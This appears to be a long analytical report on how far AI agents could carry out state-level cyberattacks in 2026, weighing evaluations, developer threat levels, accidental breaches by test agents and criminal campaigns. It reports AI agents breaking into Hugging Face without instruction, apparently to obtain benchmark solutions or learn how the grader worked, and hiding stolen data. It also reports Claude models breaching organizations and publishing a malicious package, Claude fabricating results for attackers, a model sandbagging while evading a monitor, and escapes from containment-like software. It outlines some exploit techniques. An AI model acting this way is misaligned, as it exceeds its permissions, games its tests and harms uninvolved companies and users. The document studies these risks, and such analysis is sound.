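Zero Energy also lacked cloud services, real users and the forgotten old systems that usually make an attacker's work easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the result as a rapid advance since April, and AISI calls it a lower bound on the models' abilities. That is reasonable for their technical skill, but a competent security team could still have stopped the models.

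Irregular's tests are the nearest public measure of whether they could hide from such a team. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 27 to 59 percent on long attack scenarios and from 94 to 100 percent on short network attacks, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evasion tasks. The evasion score is imprecise because the whole set of short tasks has just 22 challenges. Still, Astra, which went on to beat Zero Energy, was apparently no better at hiding than Sol, which failed there every time.

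### Measuring skill in hours

AISI also tracks progress with a *cyber time horizon*, the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a chosen reliability, usually 80 percent. The tasks are narrower than a range and cover skills such as taking a program apart or attacking a website. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate times for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

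In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The difference adds up quickly:

horizon after *t* months = horizon now × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time)

A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI gets a similar figure, 4.2 months, from the software tasks of METR, a research non-profit, so the trend is probably not specific to AISI's own tests.

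Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not measure the margin well. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI also limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth of what it allows on a range. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare but understates what a well-funded attacker could get from them. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it would take about 29 months to grow from 16 minutes to 20 hours. Yet Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour range roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5's release, though it was allowed 40 times the tokens and had a success rate of only 30 percent. The horizon is useful for judging the pace of progress but is a poor guide to the largest attack a model can complete.

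### What High and Critical mean

AI companies also judge their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous ability and requires safeguards for them. A model counts as High if it can write zero-day exploits that break into well-defended systems from a distance, or if it gives people meaningful help with complicated, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites.

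A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits of every severity for them, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

The Critical threshold requires a model to work alone, while helping a human attacker can be enough for High. Only the description of High mentions stealth, so a model could reach Critical by writing exploits in a laboratory without having to avoid detection. The description of Critical also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

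OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution. The company had already said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. Because OpenAI applies the label even when in doubt, it is likely to do so whether or not the ability exists, so the label should hardly change an observer's estimate.

On September 1, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. This was a firmer claim than it had made on August 7, when it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

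### The evidence for Astra's designation

The strongest evidence is the pair of attacks on an unnamed browser and an unnamed operating system. In what OpenAI calls "expert-led" tests, the experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but OpenAI barred them from offering ideas or steering the research, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra had the targets' source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents.

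After 29 hours, Astra had a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defenses in the public version. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. The operating-system exploit took at most 12 hours.

These results come close to the first definition of Critical, since Astra found the flaws and wrote the exploits itself. But they cover only two systems, which is weak evidence for "many". OpenAI writes that its targets included a browser and an operating system, but it doesn't list any others or say how often Astra failed. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, which also counts against "many" unless the two organizations use "hardened" differently.

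OpenAI's other tests vary in how much evidence they add. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench partly reflects memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and used that instead. SRE-Bench avoids this problem by using 19 privately written programs, in 262 compiled versions. The model has to work out what each one does without its source code. With four tries at each, Astra fully solved 99.2 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This skill matters because state attackers, unlike the contestants in DARPA's challenge, often have to work without source code.

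OpenAI also built 22 challenges around software similar to what it uses to contain its own models. Astra broke through in ten and Sol in one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI's real systems have further barriers around this kind of software, so breaking through it would not by itself have let the model out.

The system card names one outside tester for the cyber results, Irregular. AISI also contributed to the card, but on how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning. OpenAI withheld the names of the hacked products, their exact settings and how the exploits worked, because the flaws might still be unpatched. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the two most important tests. Zero Energy later gave independent evidence of Astra's skill, but on a network attack rather than a browser attack.

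Astra's failures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI instructed it to deliberately answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected this in fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all cases for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably. There is no evidence that Astra held back in the hacking tests, but a low score from a model that can hide deliberate failure is less reassuring than it used to be.

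### How other developers draw the line

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set one cyber threshold at the point where a model's help cuts the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. A model could cross that threshold without completing any attack itself if it saved skilled people enough work. This threshold better reflects how a state agency would probably use AI, but it is harder to test because someone has to estimate what the attack would have cost without the model.

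Anthropic's 2025 policy called for continued assessment of hacking ability but set no formal threshold for it. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic evaluates the model against specific threat models for chemical and biological weapons and a capability threshold for autonomy, and covers hacking in a separate chapter. It still restricted access to the model because of the model's hacking ability.

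Readers therefore can't use the labels to rank models from different companies. Mythos Preview never received a level comparable to Critical, although it had produced a browser exploit chain, with human help, almost five months before OpenAI's announcement. If a company has no threshold, or a different one, the lack of a declaration is weak evidence about what its models can do.

### How much a declaration proves

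A developer can test a model without safeguards, read its reasoning in full and try versions that the public never gets. But the developer also has reasons to overstate or understate the danger, because calling a model dangerous advertises its capability, and admitting that it has crossed a threshold can bring expensive obligations.

GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and its release caused no catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, this is partly why skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities. It is weak evidence of exaggeration, because OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped attackers, and a careful spy would not have caused a visible disaster.

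Along with its declaration, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These disruptions make it less likely that the announcement was only publicity. But the designation did not stop OpenAI from selling the model, which it released two days later.

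The published tests and AISI's later result deserve more weight than the label. Together, they are good evidence that Astra can do much of the technical work of an attack without human guidance, including exploits against at least two hardened products. They are much weaker evidence that it could carry out an operation like a leading state's, which usually also requires stealth.

### From internal test to public statement

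OpenAI issued its first warning unusually fast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company ran the tests "over the past few days" and reached its conclusion the night before publishing. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The formal designation came 25 days after the first warning, and the system card with the details followed two days later.

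AISI's independent confirmation, the Zero Energy result, was published 116 days after OpenAI's first warning. AISI may have spent part of that time repairing its own security. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had paused its highest-risk hacking tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people, and that it could resume most testing only around October 1. AISI also didn't publish its February time-horizon estimate until May, by which time Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had overtaken it.

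All these delays are measured from the first test, but a model may have gained the ability earlier in training. Hacking results can change noticeably without a new model release, as they did between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

People who want to run such a model without a company's safeguards usually have to wait for a downloadable one. AISI found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests, one of them matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on ranges. If the same gap holds for GPT-6 Astra, a downloadable model with its hacking skills would appear between January and April 2027.

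## What have AI agents done to real companies' systems?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over a weekend. Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face had security staff. OpenAI was testing the agents on the exploit benchmark ExploitGym, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. Other developers' agents also entered real systems without permission that year, mostly during tests. These accidents are the best public evidence of what AI agents can do outside a simulation, though many of the targets were easy.

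### The weekend at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it. Both ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability.

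Hugging Face shows previews of the datasets that users upload, so its servers have to open strangers' files, like the picture program on the law firm's mail server. The agents could upload files using 14 sets of login credentials they had found in a public dataset. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes how one agent uploaded a dataset with a file that listed some of its contents as stored at a location on Hugging Face's own server. The server fetched and displayed those contents, which included credentials for the company's internal systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's software checked which web addresses a dataset could draw on, but not whether it pointed to local files.

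Agents then ran their own commands on the server by hiding them in a dataset's settings, where the server expected a text template with blanks to fill in. Neither trick involved taking control of memory, so the mitigations that make browser exploits difficult hardly mattered.

The agents ran code on 41 servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator rights in several *clusters*, groups of servers that a company manages together. One stolen credential helped a great deal because a configuration mistake had given it full rights in several clusters. The agents also copied four private code repositories and took keys to the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

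They changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to the company's software, but it never got into a release. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to hold ExploitGym and similar test material.

These facts come from the developer and the victim, and both have reputations to protect. But the two companies worked partly from different records and agree on the main route the agents took. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and did not check OpenAI's report. So their work is better evidence of how the agents in the transcripts cooperated than of what those agents reached.

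### Was Hugging Face a hardened target?

Hugging Face partly met only the last of the three senses of "hardened", a defended organization. It had monitoring tools and staff, who found the intruder and cut it off. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. But several tools raised alarms during the attack, and noze notes that nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend helped the agents.

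The dataset program was not hardened. Its flaws were apparently new to Hugging Face but of well-known types. The servers were not hardened either, since a program that took over one of them could read cloud credentials and long-lived keys.

The break-in would probably not have been hard for a competent human team. Hugging Face's engineers wrote that a capable human could have exploited the same flaws, in a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A crime syndicate at RAND's OC3 level could probably have got as far, but is unlikely to have done it in 13 hours.

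The speed came largely from the number of actions attempted. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. Of these, 7,677 took place on July 11, or one every 11 seconds on average.

The agents' organization was more surprising. METR found that one agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and that others passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. An OC4 operation with a hundred people depends on the ability to coordinate, which benchmarks that test one agent at a time don't measure.

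GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One of its agents repeated the template trick on another server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get wider access. The model later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. An attacker can apparently use a working method from a more capable model without having the skill to go much further.

The agents did some things that would help an attacker hide. They sent commands through ordinary public websites and encoded what they stole, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Still, Hugging Face shut them out after about two and a half days, while the SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about 23 months. The agents were also careful about damage. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), a Hugging Face employee says they ran every destructive cloud command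 in a mode that only simulates the result.

### Easier targets

During the same attack, OpenAI's agents also got into four accounts on four other services. One customer of the cloud company Modal had left a program open to the internet without a password. An agent took full control of that customer's compartment on Modal but did not breach Modal itself. At a storage company that OpenAI does not name, the agents used publicly exposed credentials to get into a customer's account, where they kept stolen data and attack files. Neither target was well defended, and a competent human attacker would have had little trouble with either.

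Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials before. On May 13, one agent used a credential to look for a file, and on May 26 others used six more to create a repository. These were unauthorized uses of real accounts, but they required no exploit.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own past hacking tests. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006 in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. Willison considered these incidents less impressive than OpenAI's. The six runs affected three organizations, and four of the runs affected the same one. The models had been given a fictional scenario and told to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. These figures don't give a success rate, because not all of the other runs were attempts on real companies.

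Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That is weak evidence of stealth, since poor monitoring would explain it just as well.

One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Like the SolarWinds attack, this one used software that others install, but it didn't require breaking into a company first, because anyone can publish on PyPI. A competent human could easily have published such a package, although getting a particular well-defended company to install it would be harder.

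In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found only while preparing material for METR. Anthropic disclosed the case in September 2026.

### When the public found out

The delays below for Hugging Face run from July 11, when the agents first got data out of its servers. The delays for the Anthropic cases are ranges because only the month of each event is known.

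| Case | Event | Detection | Public disclosure | Event to detection | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13, by Hugging Face | July 16 | About 2 days | 5 days |
| OpenAI's responsibility for it | July 11 | July 20, by OpenAI with Hugging Face's help | July 21 | 9 days | 10 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | Late July, by Anthropic | July 30 | About 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |
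| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August, by Anthropic | September | 6 to 8 months | 7 to 8 months |

Two other cases also took months to become public. In June, an agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the public learned of it roughly three months later. Google's Gemini models reached companies in tests run by Irregular, and this became public after roughly four months. Meta's models also reached companies in Irregular's tests. A long delay is weak evidence of skill, though, because a trivial break-in can go unnoticed as easily as a skilled one.

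The Hugging Face case became public quickly because the company noticed the attack and chose to publish. On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, after an alert about its internal systems led it to credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

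Outsiders waited longer for enough detail to judge the agents' skill. Hugging Face published its technical timeline 16 days after the break-in began, and OpenAI and METR published their reports after 46 days. The public learned of the May 13 credential use up to 105 days after it happened.

Anthropic discovered its cases because it had kept full transcripts and chose to search them. Two of the three organizations might otherwise never have known. Criminals and spies also have records of what their agents do, but no reason to publish them, so a deliberate attack of equal skill would probably have a longer delay than those in the table.

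### Soft targets, or a warning?

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face attack was new in its speed and autonomy, but not in its methods. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of METR's investigators, takes the attack more seriously, calling it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

One reason to discount these incidents is that an agent that gets onto the internet will get furthest where defenses are weakest, and most failed attempts never make the news. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents also tried other attacks without success. This selection effect explains the incidents involving exposed accounts well, but it explains the Hugging Face incident less well.

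The agents chose that company because they expected it to hold material about their test. Hugging Face believes they wanted the test's solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked. Either way, they targeted a specific company and got in despite its monitoring and staff. The developer is also unlikely to have staged an incident that embarrassed it and led it to shut down the model responsible. The breach is therefore strong evidence that agents can carry out a complete intrusion against a moderately defended company. It is much weaker evidence that they can match the attacks of leading states, because a good criminal team could have done the same.

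An attack directed by a person would probably have done more harm. The agents had keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging, but had little use for its customers' data. A human attacker could have spent the same two days trying to steal that data or sabotage the company, and could have steered the agents away from some of their thousands of useless actions.

This argument is strongest for attackers who need access for only a few days. The agents succeeded by trying many things, which also set off the alarms that exposed them. A spy who needed to stay for a year would have to get in with far fewer mistakes, and none of these incidents shows that agents can do that.

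An authorized test could provide better evidence than another accident of whether AI can breach well-defended systems as leading states do. A company with a capable security team could agree to let agents attack its real network without telling the team when. If the agents reached a goal set in advance and stayed undetected for several weeks, that would be much closer to what leading states do than anything that happened at Hugging Face.

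## What do reports on real attackers show?

Criminals and spies deliberately use AI agents to break into systems, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Between 2025 and late 2026, these attackers let the agents do more and more of each intrusion, and in one case the agents found a zero-day themselves. But most known victims were poorly defended, and investigators often learned what the AI had done only because the attackers left their own servers unsecured.

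### What investigators can see

AI companies can read what customers type into their accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how APT27, a group linked to China, used Google's Gemini model to write software that probably manages a network of relay devices, which attackers use to hide where their traffic comes from. No public test covers this part of a state operation, so account logs can be very useful. But each company can see only its own customers' activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes an attacker who directed his campaign with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so an American provider's logs would have missed much of it.

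After a break-in, victims often hire incident responders to examine their machines. The responders can reconstruct what the intruder did, but they may find no evidence of whether a person or an AI model chose each command.

Decoy servers catch attackers who search widely. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, writes that the company's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit new flaws in PHP, a common web programming language, four days before anyone disclosed them. Decoys are less likely to catch a spy who wants one ministry's letters, because that spy has little reason to touch them.

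The most complete evidence of how attackers use AI comes from their own machines. Coding assistants log their users' instructions, and Cisco Talos' *keep going bro youve got this* draws on a large collection of logs that attackers left behind. Investigators can use these logs to see which ideas came from the person and which from the model. Attackers who secure their machines don't leave this evidence for others to find.

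### Anthropic's two cases of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the victims. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organizations within a month, including hospitals and government bodies.

That November, Anthropic reported a more autonomous campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The operators told Claude it was doing authorized security testing and directed it at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it.

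If people still do 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff can run at most five to ten times as many operations:

1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

The real gain was probably smaller, because Anthropic's percentage leaves out planning and choosing targets. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

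Security researchers complained, fairly, that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses or fingerprints of the attackers' files, that other defenders could look for in their own networks. Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions and Claude's replies, so it was in a good position to judge how much Claude did. Outsiders have much less reason to be confident about the link to the Chinese state, because they haven't seen the evidence for it.

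### From an AI-built zero-day to automatic attacks

In February 2026, Google described attackers as only beginning to show interest in AI agents. In May, its threat analysts reported the first zero-day exploit they believed was developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it widely against a popular tool for managing servers, but Google told the tool's maker about it and may have stopped the attack before it began.

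The exploit bypassed the tool's second login check, such as a code sent to the user's phone. The programmers had written an exception that made the software trust some requests it should have checked. Using such an exception doesn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer would probably miss it. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, which makes this flaw much less powerful than one that works without them.

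Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which was full of tutorial-like explanations and gave the flaw a severity score that did not exist. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked the model to write the exploit.

In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. By mid-November it had seen one, after its analysts found an unprotected server running exploit_agent, a program connected to several AI models. The program compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it without waiting for a person.

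These were n-days, so the program had a strong hint about where each flaw was. The server also held stolen data, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not show that exploit_agent's attacks had obtained it. Google also did not say how many victims there were. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee went a little further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, describing the case as using AI all the way to unauthorized access.

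Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that a note on the server called the program a "pilot", so its operator may still have been testing it. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After PHP's developers fixed the flaws that Amazon's decoys had recorded, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online, but they did not work. Google's discovery is strong evidence that somebody had automated the whole process, but it does not show how often the process succeeded.

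### The zero-day in MONAI Label

Amazon's account of a campaign in September 2026 is more detailed because its analysts found the attackers' control panel open on the internet, with no password. The panel was part of Cairn, a free program that directs AI agents in security tests, and it held the operator's instructions and a history of what the agents did.

The operator gave the agents a list of addresses at universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) dates the start of the attacks to September 8. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on a database server that accepted connections from anyone. They tried and failed to load their own code, escape the server's sandbox and corrupt its memory.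 Elsewhere they collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories and research papers, then tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords, none of which worked.

The agents then came to MONAI Label, a program that research teams use to mark up medical scans. Anyone who uploads a scan also names the file, and the program adds this name to the address of its storage folder. It did not check that the resulting address was still inside the folder, so a name that began with the symbols for "go up one folder" could put a file elsewhere on the server. The agents went from studying the program's interface to writing files this way in about 11 minutes.

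They did not yet control the server. In a later session, they planted a file that the programming language Python runs whenever it starts. They then asked MONAI Label to begin a training job. The job started Python, which ran their file and gave them full control of the machine. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the whole operation took about 48 hours.

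The operator stepped in for one session and gave the agents a connection into a second university that ran the same software. Amazon believes the attacker had broken in there the same way but has not confirmed it.

Amazon links the campaign to China with moderate confidence. The instructions were in Simplified Chinese, the settings used China's time zone, and the targets would probably interest China. Amazon did not name a group or establish that any government was involved.

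This is better evidence of AI discovery than Google's case in May, since Amazon could follow the agents' work instead of judging a finished script by its style. But the flaw was easy to reach. MONAI Label runs without a login unless an administrator turns one on, and its newest release was from 2024. Failing to check a file name is also a very old kind of mistake. The agents had spent most of a day failing against a database that anyone could connect to, and 30,000 password attempts would probably have alerted a competent security team. The case shows that an attacker's agents can find a new flaw in neglected software by themselves, but it is weak evidence that they could do so in hardened code.

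### Hundreds of victims at once

Other attackers used AI agents to break into many organizations quickly. In late August 2026, unknown intruders exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. No public report links AI to those first attacks. PaperCut's maker released emergency patches on August 28, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026).

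A second campaign breached its first victim three days later. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) summarizes an investigation of it by the security company GreyNoise. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, ran a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Starting from an empty workspace, the attacker breached the first victim in under four hours. The agents later broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds, and they took over at least 440 servers in total.

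However, the agents gained control of the wider network at only 12 of the 395 organizations, or about 3 percent. Just over half of the victims were in education. The agents also attacked targets in countries the operator had told them to avoid, including Russia. Such a mistake could cause serious harm to a state. The operator still had to decide what to do next, and Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA* reports that some break-ins went unused for days because he gave no further instructions.

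In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, another free program that directs AI agents. Its developer had released it in July for authorized tests, and attackers were using it by August. Some intrusions took under three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to cheap DeepSeek models, which rarely refused when a user described an attack as a security test.

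Some ARTEX users appear to have links to states. Microsoft attributed an October attack on customers of ConnectWise, an American software company, to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports attempted logins to more than 2,250 customer systems, though some accounts wrongly say the attackers gained access to that many. The security company Huntress confirmed at least 162 break-ins, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

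Accounts of a second Chinese group, Vapor Panda, differ even more. iAfrica reports at least nine compromised organizations out of more than 200 targets, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike, but they may define a breach differently. Until CrowdStrike's numbers are clearer, the case is weak evidence of how often the agents succeed.

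### Were all the targets soft?

Early in 2026, Amazon found an attacker who had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls without exploiting any flaw in them. When he met stronger defenses, he moved on to easier targets, Moses said in CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*. The AI helped him attack many organizations but did not make him much better at attacking any one of them.

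Later victims included organizations with more to protect. According to UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found zero-day flaw in 11 minutes*, the security company Palo Alto Networks counted 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 chip companies, defense organizations and civil society groups. The agents compromised at least ten of these, stole personal data, created administrator accounts that would let them return, and altered a voting document on industry standards.

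This is the best evidence that attackers' agents can defeat more than schools and careless companies. But even a defense company can have a forgotten website that nobody monitors. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding such places, including supplier portals and old services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. A victim's industry is therefore weak evidence of how well it defended the system the agents entered.

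The agents were also easy to notice. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", and the FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy. Being noticed is a bigger problem for spies than for thieves who need only a few hours inside.

### Counting exploited zero-days

If AI were helping attackers find many new flaws, the number of zero-days used in real attacks should rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as an exploited zero-day if somebody used it maliciously before a patch was public. By this definition, the number rose from about eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month between January and August 2026, with 22 in August.

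August accounts for about half of that increase. The other seven months averaged only slightly more than 2025:

(8 × 11 − 22) ÷ 7 ≈ 9.4

A single month can be unusual for reasons unrelated to AI. Google's researchers warn that software makers' disclosure schedules and individual attack campaigns can easily shift such small numbers, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). PaperCut presumably accounts for two of August's 22 vulnerabilities, although the attackers used both in one exploit chain. Better detection would also raise the count, even if attackers did nothing differently.

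Exploited n-days increased much more than zero-days. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. These totals appear to include zero-days, in which case n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches, as exploit_agent did, than to search for new flaws.

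Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days could mean either that AI is not yet good enough to find important ones, or that states and exploit brokers are finding many and keeping them secret. He considers the second explanation less likely because so many researchers are using AI to look for such flaws. The first doesn't fit well either, because by September models had found zero-days in browsers and other hardened software.

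Perhaps many attackers don't need zero-days. Of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that Huntress tracks, 47 percent ran versions so old that no patch existed for them at the end of August. An attacker could get into those with a recent n-day. The monthly count is therefore a weak indicator of what AI can do. A large rise lasting several months would be more informative, especially if the new flaws were in browsers and phones.

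### The attackers nobody sees

Investigators have learned most about the attackers who mistakenly left their systems or files open to the internet. The Cairn panel, the Fortinet attacker's files and the server with exploit_agent were all exposed, as were the directories that Hunt.io, a security company, examined in *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels by early November.

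Suppose 100 groups use AI agents, and ten of them are careful. If investigators have a 50 percent chance of exposing each careless group and a 2 percent chance of exposing each careful one, they would expect to expose 45 careless groups and 0.2 careful ones:

90 × 0.5 = 45 and 10 × 0.02 = 0.2

In this invented example, one in ten groups that attack with AI is careful, but readers of reports on the attacks would probably conclude that all of the groups are careless.

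The bias affects what reports show about attackers' aims as well as their skill. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Google's chief threat analyst explains that criminals tend to use a zero-day quickly and against many victims because extortion alerts the victim. A spy can use the same flaw against three organizations for a year. The criminal's attack is far more likely to appear in Google's count, even though the spy may have the better exploit.

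Some state-linked groups appear in these reports. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them. But a skilled agency could run a private model on its own computers, which would leave no account logs for an AI company to read. If it also kept its control panel off the internet and attacked only targets it had already studied, investigators would have little chance of finding its server or catching it with a decoy.

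Incident responders who examine a victim's records could find an intrusion, as FireEye did in the SolarWinds case, and still not recognize AI's part in it. In May, Google spotted the AI-built zero-day because of odd comments in its code, which an agency could delete in seconds. The lack of public reports of top agencies using AI to breach hardened targets is therefore very weak evidence that they don't.

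Evidence from a victim would be more convincing than another exposed control panel. If responders found that an AI system had stayed inside a well-guarded organization for months, and could show which decisions the system had made alone, that would be a strong but late milestone.

### How long the reports take

| Case | Known start | Public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 | November 13, 2025 | About 2 months from detection |
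| AI campaign against PaperCut | August 31, 2026 | By September 11 | At most 11 days |
| Cairn and MONAI Label | September 8, 2026 | November 20 | 73 days |
| ARTEX | August 2026 or earlier | FBI alert on November 13 | At least 2½ months |

PaperCut's delay was short because hundreds of organizations were under attack and the maker had already warned its customers. There were signs of trouble with ARTEX before the FBI's alert. Its developer withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse.

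In the MONAI Label case, the program's maintainers added a fix to their public source code on October 19. They did not publish a warning until November 18 or an installable version until November 22, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026).

Google recorded 90 exploited zero-days for 2025, but that figure may change as more past incidents come to light, according to *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (Tarre, 2026).

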